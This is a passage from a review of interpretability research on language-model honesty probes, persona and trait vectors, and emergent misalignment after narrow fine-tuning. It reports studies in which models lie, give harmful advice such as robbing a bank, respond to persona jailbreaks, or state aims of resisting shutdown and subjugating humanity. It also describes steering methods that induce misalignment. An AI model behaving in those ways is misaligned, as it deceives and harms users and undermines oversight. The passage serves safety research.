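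Nyoma then tested probes on lies from a different template, a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. The average score was 0.87 within a model family and 0.82 across families, so the probe had learned more than the wording of one template. But both templates include a request to deceive, and a probe that detected this request would also transfer between them. Prompt length may also have helped the probe. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length as the others, transfer from Qwen to a Phi-3 model fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, although transfer between Qwen and a third family still worked. Nyoma could not tell whether the probe had relied on length or the padding had disturbed Phi-3.

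Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models, which either acted as ordinary assistants or played one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a medieval physician. In the original data, false answers always follow a character prompt, so a probe can succeed by detecting the prompt. To remove this confound, the researchers made a stricter version in which they inserted both true and false answers after the same character prompt.

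They also built a test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeys it. A probe that tracks obedience instead of truth will score the wrong answer higher than the correct one. The table gives AUROC scores for five of the ten probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
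| True and false facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts, including true answers that disobey an instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe in the last row on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, plus examples with prompts that required the wrong answer. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because the training data separated truth from obedience. The 0.976 is more informative, because the training data included no character prompts of this kind. It is evidence for a direction that tracks the model's default belief well beyond the data used to find it. It also shows that earlier failures to transfer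 came partly from the choice of training examples.

Other confounds may remain. In a Gemma model, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests, but it scored only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

The new probe's success also does not settle what Ying and colleagues found, because the two studies label some cases in opposite ways. When a model gives a true answer despite instructions to give a false one, von Klinski and colleagues label the answer honest, while Ying and colleagues label it a lie. No probe can match both labels, so anyone looking for a general honesty direction has to decide whether such answers count as honest before collecting activations.

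### Reading honesty and causing it

Steering with a direction that detects truth in many domains doesn't necessarily make a model more truthful. Ying and colleagues tested this in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 1,024 factual questions, each paired with its correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They steered the model with one general direction and 14 domain-specific ones, and measured the change in the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

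The domain-specific directions raised this measure by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small. Relative to the wrong answer, the correct answer became about 5% more likely with the domain-specific directions and about 7% less likely with the general one. The domain-specific directions worked mainly by making wrong answers less probable. The general direction made both answers more probable, especially the wrong one.

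Ying and colleagues consider one explanation, that the general direction is a combination of specific directions and only the specific ones affect the output. This would weaken steering even if every component were useful. A unit vector that combines 14 perpendicular directions equally pushes along each one only 27% as far as a unit vector in that direction alone. Some components may also do harm, since the sycophancy direction lowered the measure even more than the general direction did.

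The test may also have favoured the specific directions. Its questions were factual and gave the model no reason to lie, so it measured confidence in correct answers more than honesty, which gave directions from factual domains an advantage. The researchers' use of logistic regression could have weakened all the directions, since Marks and Tegmark had found that it produces worse steering vectors than a difference in means, but that would not explain why the general direction did worse than the specific ones.

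Nyoma tested steering on lies more directly, using the average difference between activations during lies and during honest answers. Adding this difference made the model's answers to all eight test questions incoherent, such as "Snowfall" in place of Everest. They looked like lies at first because the correct word was missing, but none was a plausible lie. Subtracting the difference while the model was lying did not restore the truth in any of eight cases. The small model and few questions make this weak evidence about language models in general, but here the direction clearly identified lies well and gave no useful control over them.

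The sycophancy data would allow a better test, because researchers know which answer the model gave before the user stated a preference. They could steer the model separately along a general truth direction and a sycophancy direction, and count how often it keeps its original answer under pressure. The test would also need cases where the user is right and the model is wrong. Otherwise, a direction that only made the model keep its answers, right or wrong, would look like one that made it honest.

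## Character traits and power-seeking: what trait vectors can and cannot move

The methods used for refusal and honesty also apply to character traits such as carelessness, selfishness and hunger for power. In 2025 Chen and colleagues proposed a way to compute a direction, which they called a persona vector, for any trait that can be described in words. Other researchers have since built persona vectors for dozens of traits.

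### How a persona vector is built

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, reuse the method and describe its steps:

1. A strong language model reads a description of the trait. It writes five pairs of system prompts, one prompt in each pair calling for the trait and the other for its absence. It also writes 40 questions likely to bring the trait out, and a scoring guide.
2. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt. Another language model, the judge, can score each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expresses the trait.
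3. At each layer, researchers compute the difference in means between the two groups of answers.
4. They keep the vector from the layer where steering works best and test it on the other half of the questions.

The judge's scores can also serve as a filter. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used only pairs in which the answer meant to show the trait scored at least 50 and its counterpart scored below 50.

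The procedure returns one vector for any description, even if the description covers several unrelated things. It also compares a model told to play a part with one told not to, so the vector may partly represent playing a part, as the lie probes trained on role-play did.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists both monitoring and steering among the uses of persona vectors. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), projections onto such vectors rose roughly linearly with the trait level specified in the system prompt, on a scale from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues also linked the vectors to changes in character after further training, which can push a model along these directions unexpectedly. These changes came from training rather than steering, though a correlation alone would not show causation.

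### The Assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how many directions are needed to describe the characters a model can play. They had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. They averaged the activations for each role and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the averages differ most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components explained 70% of the variance between roles. They repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles and again found few important dimensions.

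These numbers are small for vectors with thousands of entries, but a model may still have more than a dozen or so traits. Averaging over 1,200 answers removes most of the variation within a role, and the remaining 30% of the variance could contain many narrower traits. On ordinary chat conversations, the components explained only 19–34% of the variance in activations.

The first component was similar in all three models, with fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The models' default persona, the helpful Assistant, was near one end of this component but closer to the middle of the others. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant axis as the average activation of the default persona minus the average over the other roles. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally said Alibaba had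 developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to limit harmful behaviour. Instead of adding the same vector everywhere, they intervened only when the projection fell below a threshold τ:

x′ = x − v · min(x·v − τ, 0)

where v has length one. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. A projection of 7 stays as it is. With the best settings they found for two of the models, this reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

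The axis explains less of the natural variation in harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues gave a model a role in the first turn of a conversation and made a harmful request in the second. The first turn's projection onto the axis correlated with the rate of harmful replies in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, explaining 15–27% of the variance. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. The axis seems to measure how far the model has moved from its default character, while other directions help determine which character it plays instead.

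### Traits that move and traits that don't

Feng and colleagues built vectors for both ends of each of the Big Five, broad dimensions psychologists use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The table shows the judge's scores for five of the ten vectors at different steering strengths.

| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
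| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Adding the dependable or calm vector has almost no effect because the model already scores above 90 on both traits, but subtracting either one lowers the score substantially. Adding the self-interest vector raises that score to only 20.8, even though it has plenty of room to rise. Feng and colleagues attribute this to safety training. Alternatively, the model may have responded only weakly to prompts asking for self-interest, which would have made the vector a poor estimate. Steering raised carelessness from 2.8 to 96.2, so safety training doesn't block every undesirable trait.

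Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extended the comparison to 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They classed a trait as natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained at most 10 points at the highest steering strength. A trait that started below 70 was steerable if it gained at least 10 points and intractable if it gained less. Traits were also classed as intractable if the model would not produce usable examples of them. Qwen had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural ones and 1 intractable one. gpt-oss had 18, 29 and 5, not counting "evil", which it refused to write any examples of. A vector from a less restricted version of gpt-oss did produce evil answers in the original, so failure to extract a direction doesn't prove that none exists.

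The most steerable traits were mainly exaggerated or undesirable styles, such as hyperbole, impoliteness and sycophancy. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mostly brings out departures from the behaviour a model learned in training. Part of this result follows from their definitions, since a trait that scores 95 without steering can't gain more than 5 points. Feng and colleagues moved dependability and calm by subtracting vectors, which Zeng and colleagues did not do systematically. A trait labelled "natural" is therefore near its ceiling, but a direction may or may not control it. Zeng and colleagues also did not compare their vectors with random ones, and gpt-oss judged its own answers.

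Averages can also hide the failures on individual examples that Braun found. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompts for the same behaviours. These vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and a behaviour that was hard to steer with one vector tended to be hard to steer with the others. Reliability therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour and its examples than on which vector a researcher finds.

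*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* predicts steerability from how cleanly the examples separate, using the ratio

SNR = |v|² / (V₊ + V₋)

where v is the difference in means, and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the activations within the two groups. Steerability here means how fast the model's preference for one of two answers grows as the steering strength increases. Across six models and 38 sets of multiple-choice questions, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability.

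A low ratio could mean that the examples gave a poor estimate of a good direction, or that the trait has no single direction. In simulations, the ratio closely tracked how well the estimated direction matched the true one, which favours the first explanation. But the simulations all had a single true direction, so they could not test the second. Braun prefers the second explanation and thinks the model represents hard-to-steer behaviours in a way that one straight line approximates badly. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) compared five steering methods in *SteeringControl* and found that success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, so one method's failure is weak evidence that a trait has no usable direction.

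### Adding vectors together

If each trait had its own independent direction, developers could combine traits by adding vectors. Feng and colleagues had some success with this when they added the outgoing and compassionate vectors, which raised both extraversion and agreeableness on a questionnaire adapted to test behaviour.

Trait vectors can have a low average similarity without having independent effects. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity between Big Five vectors of about 0.09 in a Llama model and 0.08 in a Gemma model, which seems to support independence. But positive and negative similarities cancel in an average. If half the pairs had a similarity of 0.5 and the other half −0.32, the average would also be 0.09. The paper does report negative similarities between neuroticism and both conscientiousness and extraversion. Even vectors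 at right angles can affect the same behaviour, as some refusal directions do. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bhandari and others in which geometric independence did not guarantee independent effects.

Adding vectors together worked less well in larger tests. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as sarcasm and rhyme, in two models. Using two vectors at once reduced each trait's expression by an average of 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and how the vectors were combined. With four vectors, most methods produced no expression of the traits.

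Dilution explains some of the loss, since averaging two vectors halves the strength of each. But when Subbiah and colleagues applied each vector at full strength, usually at its own layer, expression still fell by 27 points in Qwen and 19 in Llama, and coherence scores were below 50 out of 100. These figures may not apply to safety traits, because honesty and caution often don't conflict within a sentence the way rhyme and step-by-step structure do.

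Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both fell by more than 20 points in the other 40. All 40 failures involved two steerable traits. This may be because a trait the model already expresses by default doesn't need much help from its vector. Every test used both vectors at maximum strength, so some failures may reflect the size of the disturbance more than a conflict between the traits.

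Zai and colleagues extracted a direction for each combination of traits instead of adding single-trait directions. They used eight styles of thinking from Jungian psychology and compared fictional characters who scored high on a combination with characters who scored low. For 12 combinations, the two single-trait directions together reconstructed the joint direction better than unrelated directions did, but left a substantial remainder. Each group contained only ten characters, so some of the remainder may be sampling error. If the rest is real, a persona that combines two traits has features that neither single-trait vector captures.

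### Sounding forgiving and acting forgiving

Researchers build persona vectors from prompted behaviour, but steering with trait vectors doesn't recreate the internal state that prompts produce. Li and colleagues gave a model the same personalities through a description in the system prompt, a description with example dialogues, and steering. The two kinds of prompt produced similar activations, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92, but activations under steering had similarities of only 0.11 to 0.20 to the prompted ones. A steered model can therefore sound like a prompted one while its internal state is very different, so steering experiments are uncertain evidence about how a trait works when a prompt produces it.

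The judge's scores also depend on what the model writes, which may not match what it chooses. Sun and Zhang tested this with economic games in a small Qwen model. In one game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with an altruism vector, so the vector changed decisions as well as words. Subtracting the vector had weaker effects, and strong subtraction made the model more generous in two games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism in the model's activations.

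Steering with a forgiveness vector made the model's answers sound more forgiving in every game, but its choices became less forgiving in several of them. Someone evaluating only the wording would have judged the intervention successful. In one game, the model had to decide how much money to entrust to a player who had betrayed it before. With strong steering, it wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent small amounts of around $30 as a cautious first step. Without steering, it was more inclined to sympathise with the other player and consider the possible gains.

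### What researchers have measured about power-seeking

There is little direct evidence on power-seeking vectors, and most related evidence concerns what models say. Braun and *Signatures of Steerability* both used multiple-choice questions from Perez and colleagues' 2022 collection, which includes some about whether a model wants power or wealth. Their main results, which are patterns across many behaviours, show that some stated preferences are much easier to steer than others, but not how far steering shifts a stated desire for power.

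Even if a trait vector made a model much more likely to say that it wants influence, the result would be hard to interpret. The vector might have changed what the model would do with real access, which would bear on power-seeking itself, but it might only have made the model agree with whatever the question proposes or play an ambitious character.

The audit by Zeng and colleagues included nine traits of AI agents, among them autonomous, opportunistic, resourceful and goal-oriented, but also ethical and collaborative. Both models expressed all nine by default. High scores on all of them more likely mean that the judge recognised competent, helpful answers than that the models have a built-in drive for power. In one question, another agent has stopped because its instructions are ambiguous and a deadline is close, and the model must say how it would proceed. The model answers in a single reply,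 with no permissions to request and no money to spend.

Some experiments come closer to measuring behavior. Sun and Zhang measured how much money a model kept in games, and Yap's steering vectors changed how often an agent acted without asking its user. Neither behavior amounts to power-seeking, because money kept in a one-off game gives the model no further influence, and an agent that asks fewer questions may still use only the access it was given.

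A better test would use long tasks in which an agent could acquire permissions, money or control over other systems that it doesn't need. Researchers would compare how much it acquires with and without steering, using the usual random-vector controls and checks on general competence. They would also record the projection onto the trait vector in runs without steering, to see whether the agent overreaches mainly when the projection is high.

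### One trait or several?

Geneticists studying depression faced the problem that one label can cover different conditions. The standard American criteria require at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. As a result, 227 combinations of symptoms qualify, and two patients may share only one symptom. Some symptoms include opposites, such as sleeping too much and sleeping too little. If different combinations have different causes, a study that pools the patients will find only weak effects for each cause. This is one reason Border and colleagues tested eight measures of depression instead of one.

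Power-seeking might be a similar label, covering collecting resources, asking for wider permissions, resisting shutdown and winning influence over people. An agent might collect permissions because they make later tasks easier, resist shutdown because a task is unfinished, and flatter people because training rewarded it for pleasing them. A persona vector built from the description "seeks power" would average whatever directions these behaviours have. If there were four directions of equal length, at right angles to each other, dilution of the kind suggested for the general truth direction would halve the push on each behaviour. Four separate traits could then look like one trait that is hard to steer.

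Even if the four behaviours always appeared together, they might not share an underlying cause. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Behavioral Couplings* that training documents can link unrelated behaviours. They trained models on texts about an invented character that loves quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. This alone did not make the models express either behaviour. But after further training only to show an interest in quantum mechanics, the models also began to say they aimed to subjugate humanity. Across three invented characters and two models, the second behaviour appeared in 23–93% of answers to questions designed to reveal it. When the further training instead used a similar behaviour, such as an interest in chemistry, the second behaviour appeared in at most 10% of answers from the one model tested.

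The links could also form chains. When one set of documents paired behaviours A and B and another paired B and C, training on A brought out C in 64–100% of answers, although no document mentioned A and C together. This shows that behaviours can appear together because of the stories in a model's training data. Fiction about power-hungry machines often combines hoarding resources, resisting shutdown and manipulating people, and a model could learn to link these behaviours even if nothing else connects them. However, Hahm and colleagues measured answers to questions, so their result doesn't show that a model would act on its stated aim.

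Researchers could test whether power-seeking is one trait by building a separate vector for each behaviour, such as hoarding resources or resisting shutdown, then steering with one vector and measuring the other behaviours. Both of these behaviours are unlike the default Assistant, and Lu and colleagues found traits such as "subversive" at the far end of the Assistant axis in Qwen. Two vectors could therefore overlap, and steering with one could change the other behaviour, only because both move the model away from its usual character. To check for this, researchers could remove the part of each vector that lies along the Assistant axis and repeat the test. If the effects persisted, they would be better evidence that power-seeking is one trait. If they disappeared, each behaviour would need its own measurement, because a single power-seeking score could hide a rise in one behaviour behind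 a fall in another.

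## Broad misalignment after narrow training: a shared subspace or separate directions

Hahm and colleagues linked unrelated behaviours on purpose, but such links can also appear unintentionally. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset.) The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. Other narrow datasets have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a version of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

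Training data about cars contains nothing about bank robbery, so something inside the model must connect the two. This is a problem for a distributed account in which each kind of misconduct has its own contributors, because training on one kind should then not affect the others. The connection could be a single direction, such as one for a malicious character, along which all the datasets shift the model. The datasets might instead use different directions within a shared subspace. Or harmful behavior might spread to whichever prompts the model represents as similar to the training data, which would not require a general representation of misalignment.

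### The evidence for a shared structure

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to look for the connection. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health and law. They then ranked the latents by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning, steered the original model with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving answers coherent.

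The strongest of the ten latents, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona latent, responds mainly to speech by morally questionable characters. Its activity rose more in every misaligned model in the comparison than in any aligned one. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity rose even when only 5% of the training data was bad, although models trained on that mix gave no misaligned answers in the tests.

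The other latents had different effects, however. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a satire latent did produce factual errors. Each dataset also activated a different mixture of latents, and the mixture for insecure code was the most unusual. The short list is weak evidence that there are only ten contributors, because the researchers selected latents for strong individual effects and so excluded weak ones, just as early studies of height missed genetic variants with weak effects.

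Soligo and colleagues (2025), as Nadaf recounts, reported a more concentrated result in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fine-tuned it on different datasets and computed a difference-in-means direction for each version. The directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Ablating one of them at every layer cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25% in one version and removed 78% and 90% of the misalignment in versions trained on other data. Later studies dispute this convergent direction, and Soligo and colleagues themselves cautioned that its effectiveness did not rule out a representation with more dimensions.

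They derived the direction from models that were already misaligned, so the fine-tuning could have produced it. Nadaf avoided this problem by working with the same model before any harmful training. The model wrote one answer to each question and then processed that answer twice, once after a prompt describing its author as reckless and once after one describing the author as cautious. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in the activations had to come from the prompts. Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions for each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code.

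To compare two domains, let u₁ to u₄ be perpendicular directions of length one that span the first subspace, and v₁ to v₄ the same for the second. Their overlap is

(1/4) Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)²

which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. Two subspaces that have two directions in common and are otherwise at right angles score 0.5. The average over the six pairs of domains was 0.513. Random subspaces of this size would score 4/5120, or 0.00078, so the domains overlap at 657 times the random level.

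That ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because Nadaf also found large ratios for contrasts in writing style and topic. The same procedure gave overlaps of 0.801 for style and 0.455 for topic, about 1,025 and 582 times the random level. Any consistent contrast between prompts seems to give a large ratio, probably because activations vary mainly in a small part of the space. The persona subspace is largely distinct from the other two, which is more informative than the ratio. Only about 18% of its shared core lies within the style core, and about 10% within the topic core.

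The interventions are stronger evidence. Removing the subspace throughout training on bad financial advice eliminated misaligned answers, while the random control did not. Nadaf stopped removing the subspace before the test, so the result reflects what the model had learned without it. Nadaf also added only the leading direction at each of three layers in the untouched model. Doses of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of the activation's typical length gave 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% misaligned answers. One direction per layer was therefore enough to produce the behaviour, as the weak single-direction account requires.

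These results all come from one 14-billion-parameter model. The removal also eliminated the narrow skill, so it may have taken away the model's ability to play any bad character. Part of this loss comes from the scoring. Nadaf used the same alignment score to measure broad misalignment and the narrow skill, so anything that raised alignment everywhere would lower both.

### Directions that change with the format of the data

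Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, noticed that the datasets behind the convergent direction all had the same format, in which a user asks for advice and an assistant gives it. They changed the format of some of the data but kept the content. For example, a question about whether new exercise and supplements affect eligibility to donate blood became a request for a function that decides eligibility. They also rewrote insecure code as advice. The code format produced less misalignment than the advice format in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average.

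They then compared misalignment directions from models trained on different data, averaging the cosine similarity over layers. The aesthetic dataset in the table teaches unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

| Model | First dataset | Second dataset | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice | Financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice | Insecure code | 0.18 |
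| Olmo | Medical advice | Insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice | Aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice | Medical advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice | Aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

Bad medical advice and odd musical tastes have little content in common, but their directions are more similar than those from the same medical content in two formats. Format could explain the high similarities as well as the low ones, because some of the similarity between directions from the advice datasets may come from their conversational style.

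The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave 4.48% misaligned answers. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. If all the datasets had produced the same direction, both ablations would have reduced misalignment.

The insecure-code direction could still be related to misalignment, even though ablating it made the medical model more misaligned. Ablation sets a projection to zero whatever its sign. If the medical model had a projection of −2 on a direction whose positive end means misaligned, ablation would move it two units towards misalignment. Li and colleagues report no random direction for comparison in this test, so the increase could also be a side effect of disturbing the model. In either case, the insecure-code direction did not make the medical model misaligned.

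*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also suggests that the type of task affects how far misalignment spreads. Models learned misaligned behaviour on one subject and one type of task, such as tutoring or critique. Much of the misalignment carried over to new subjects when the task stayed the same, but it fell sharply when the task changed, even if the subjects were similar.

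*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. If "misaligned" covers several conditions, as "depressed" does, one direction might account for the overall rate but not for which misaligned behaviours a model shows.

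### Predicting harm from distance

Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. To test this, they recorded the activations of models before harmful training. They averaged the activations on the training prompts to get a centre μ, and calculated the distance of each test prompt's activation x from it:

distance = 1 − cos(x, μ).

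They then fine-tuned the models and had another language model score the harmfulness of their answers to 822 prompts. Prompts nearer the centre led to more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance from the centre and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before harmful training.

Li and colleagues calculated the correlation of −0.73 from group averages, after sorting the prompts by distance and dividing them into groups of up to 20. Averaging removes most of the variation that distance doesn't explain, so the relationship looks stronger than it is for single prompts. For example, if the correlation across single prompts were −0.23, distance would explain about 5% of the variance in harm. Averaging over groups of 20 would cut the unexplained variance to a twentieth, and the correlation between group averages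 would be about −0.73. The correlation for single prompts may well be stronger than −0.23, but the grouped result cannot show how well distance predicts the answer to a particular prompt.

The −0.73 could overstate the result because it uses the best layer for each model, although the pattern appeared across many layers. In the three advice datasets, prompts near the training data were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer and could inflate the result. Li and colleagues found no strong link between open-endedness and closeness to the training data for insecure code, so open-endedness alone can't explain the pattern there.

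Distance also fails to predict harm when a prompt's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. Adding random word fragments to the end of a question changed the harmfulness of the answers considerably, but this change had close to zero correlation with distance. Li and colleagues did better with a direction fitted separately for each fine-tuned model, using that model's harm scores on the 822 prompts, which gave correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. They are the main critics of the convergent direction, but they also found that a single direction could predict some of the harm if it was fitted to the specific model and dataset.

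Independent evidence supports the more general claim that the original model partly determines where misalignment will appear. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations on test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning shifted activations in similar ways on training and test prompts.

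### How robust the phenomenon is

If emergent misalignment depends on incidental features of the data, conclusions about its internal structure may too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between risky and safe financial advice while training the Qwen model that Nadaf used. Misalignment appeared during the risky phase, mostly vanished after 40 safe examples, and did not return when risky training resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, misalignment returned.

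Rao and colleagues reproduced the phenomenon but conclude that it is brittle. They also saw one sudden turn in the fine-tuning weights, like those earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, but it did not track the misalignment scores and did not recur in later phases of training. This finding is more relevant to how the weights move during training than to whether the finished models share a direction.

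The fine-tuning method also affects how often misaligned answers appear. Most of these studies use low-rank adapters, which leave a model's weight matrices frozen and add a product BA of two thin matrices to each one. The adapter's rank, r, is the number of columns in B, and the adapter can change a matrix's output only within r directions. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code with adapters of different ranks. The share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, produced almost none.

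One proposed explanation is that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens an existing bad character that writes such code. With more capacity, the model can learn the skill without strengthening that character. This fits the finding that activations moved towards the misalignment direction with low-rank adapters and away from it with full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still gave about 22% misaligned answers, so capacity matters more for some datasets than for others. With insecure code, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models gave no more than about 2% misaligned answers at every adapter rank.

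Whether training uses a shared direction may therefore depend on the dataset, the model's size and the training method. Nadaf cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only 2 of 12 open-weight models consistently became misaligned across repeated runs.

### Do the results conflict?

The main studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Model size | When the direction was found | Training data | Directions used |
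|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues | 14 billion | After harmful training | Mainly advice | One |
| Nadaf | 14 billion | Before harmful training | Advice, with code only in some tests | Up to four at each of three layers |
| Li and colleagues | 32 billion | After harmful training | Advice and code | One |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Mainly 32 billion | After harmful training | Code and advice | One |

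The first three studies largely agree on advice data and differ mainly on code. Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between medical and financial advice, close to the values above 0.8 in Soligo's study. Nadaf compared how three advice datasets shifted the model's activations and got a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for random adapters.

Nadaf's evidence on code is weaker than the figure of 657 suggests. The code subspace overlapped with the others, but it came from telling the original model that an author was reckless. This shows that the model represents a reckless programmer much as it represents a reckless doctor, but not that training on insecure code uses that representation. Nadaf tested removal on financial and sports advice, not on code. In this 14-billion-parameter model, insecure code led to only 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers, fewer than the 4.5–8.0% from the same code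 presented as teaching material, so there was little of the usual effect of insecure code to explain.

A shared subspace with more than one dimension could resolve more of the disagreement. Suppose the subspace is a plane in which advice data shifts the model along (1, 0) and insecure code shifts it along (0, 1). The two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0, as Li and colleagues found for medical advice and insecure code, and ablating one leaves the other in place. Removing the whole plane during training would still prevent both shifts. A shared subspace and separate directions are therefore compatible. Researchers could test whether both are present by removing Nadaf's subspace during training on insecure code, in a model where that training has a clear effect.

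Cosine similarity is unreliable here, as it was for truth probes. Drake and Eberstadt compared misalignment directions from a base model and its chat version and found a similarity of about 0.80 on the raw activations, but only about 0.31 after correcting for how widely activations vary along each direction. The same correction might raise or lower the cosines that Li and colleagues report, so their ablation result is better evidence of a difference.

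The distance result also doesn't rule out a shared direction. Fine-tuning could push activations along one direction on every prompt, but push harder on prompts that resemble the training data. Distance from the training data would then predict harm, and ablating the direction would remove the harm. The distance result is, however, evidence against a change of character that affects all prompts equally.

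Li and colleagues argue against the persona explanation more broadly because, on average, distance and harm were unrelated in models they prompted to be evil. But the correlation for the evil prompt varied widely between models, from −0.66 in Olmo, almost the same as after harmful training (−0.65), to +0.69 in Gemma. A persona that comes from training also may not behave like one that comes from a prompt, since even steering and prompting for the same trait leave a model in different internal states.

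### Why weight edits left the disposition in place

If a subspace carries misalignment, we should be able to delete it from the weights. Nadaf tried this in three ways. The clearest test used the untouched model, which can become misaligned when someone injects the right direction. At three layers, Nadaf edited the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one for the attention heads and one for the feed-forward network, so that they could no longer write within the persona subspace.

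The edit didn't make the model harder to misalign. Injecting the direction began to raise the model's preference for misaligned answers at the same dose as before the edit, and the preference then grew about 21% faster with the dose. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace the edit had cleared.

Nadaf did no training after the edit, so the structure re-formed in the activations without any further change to the weights. The edit changed six of the 96 matrices that write to the residual stream (two in each of the model's 48 layers), setting a few terms of the residual stream formula to zero. The other components evidently supply the same directions. The injection also bypassed the edited matrices by adding the vector straight to the activations, and the edit did not change the later layers that respond to it. The test is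 therefore good evidence that many components write to the subspace, but it could hardly have shown that the edit weakened the response to an injected vector.

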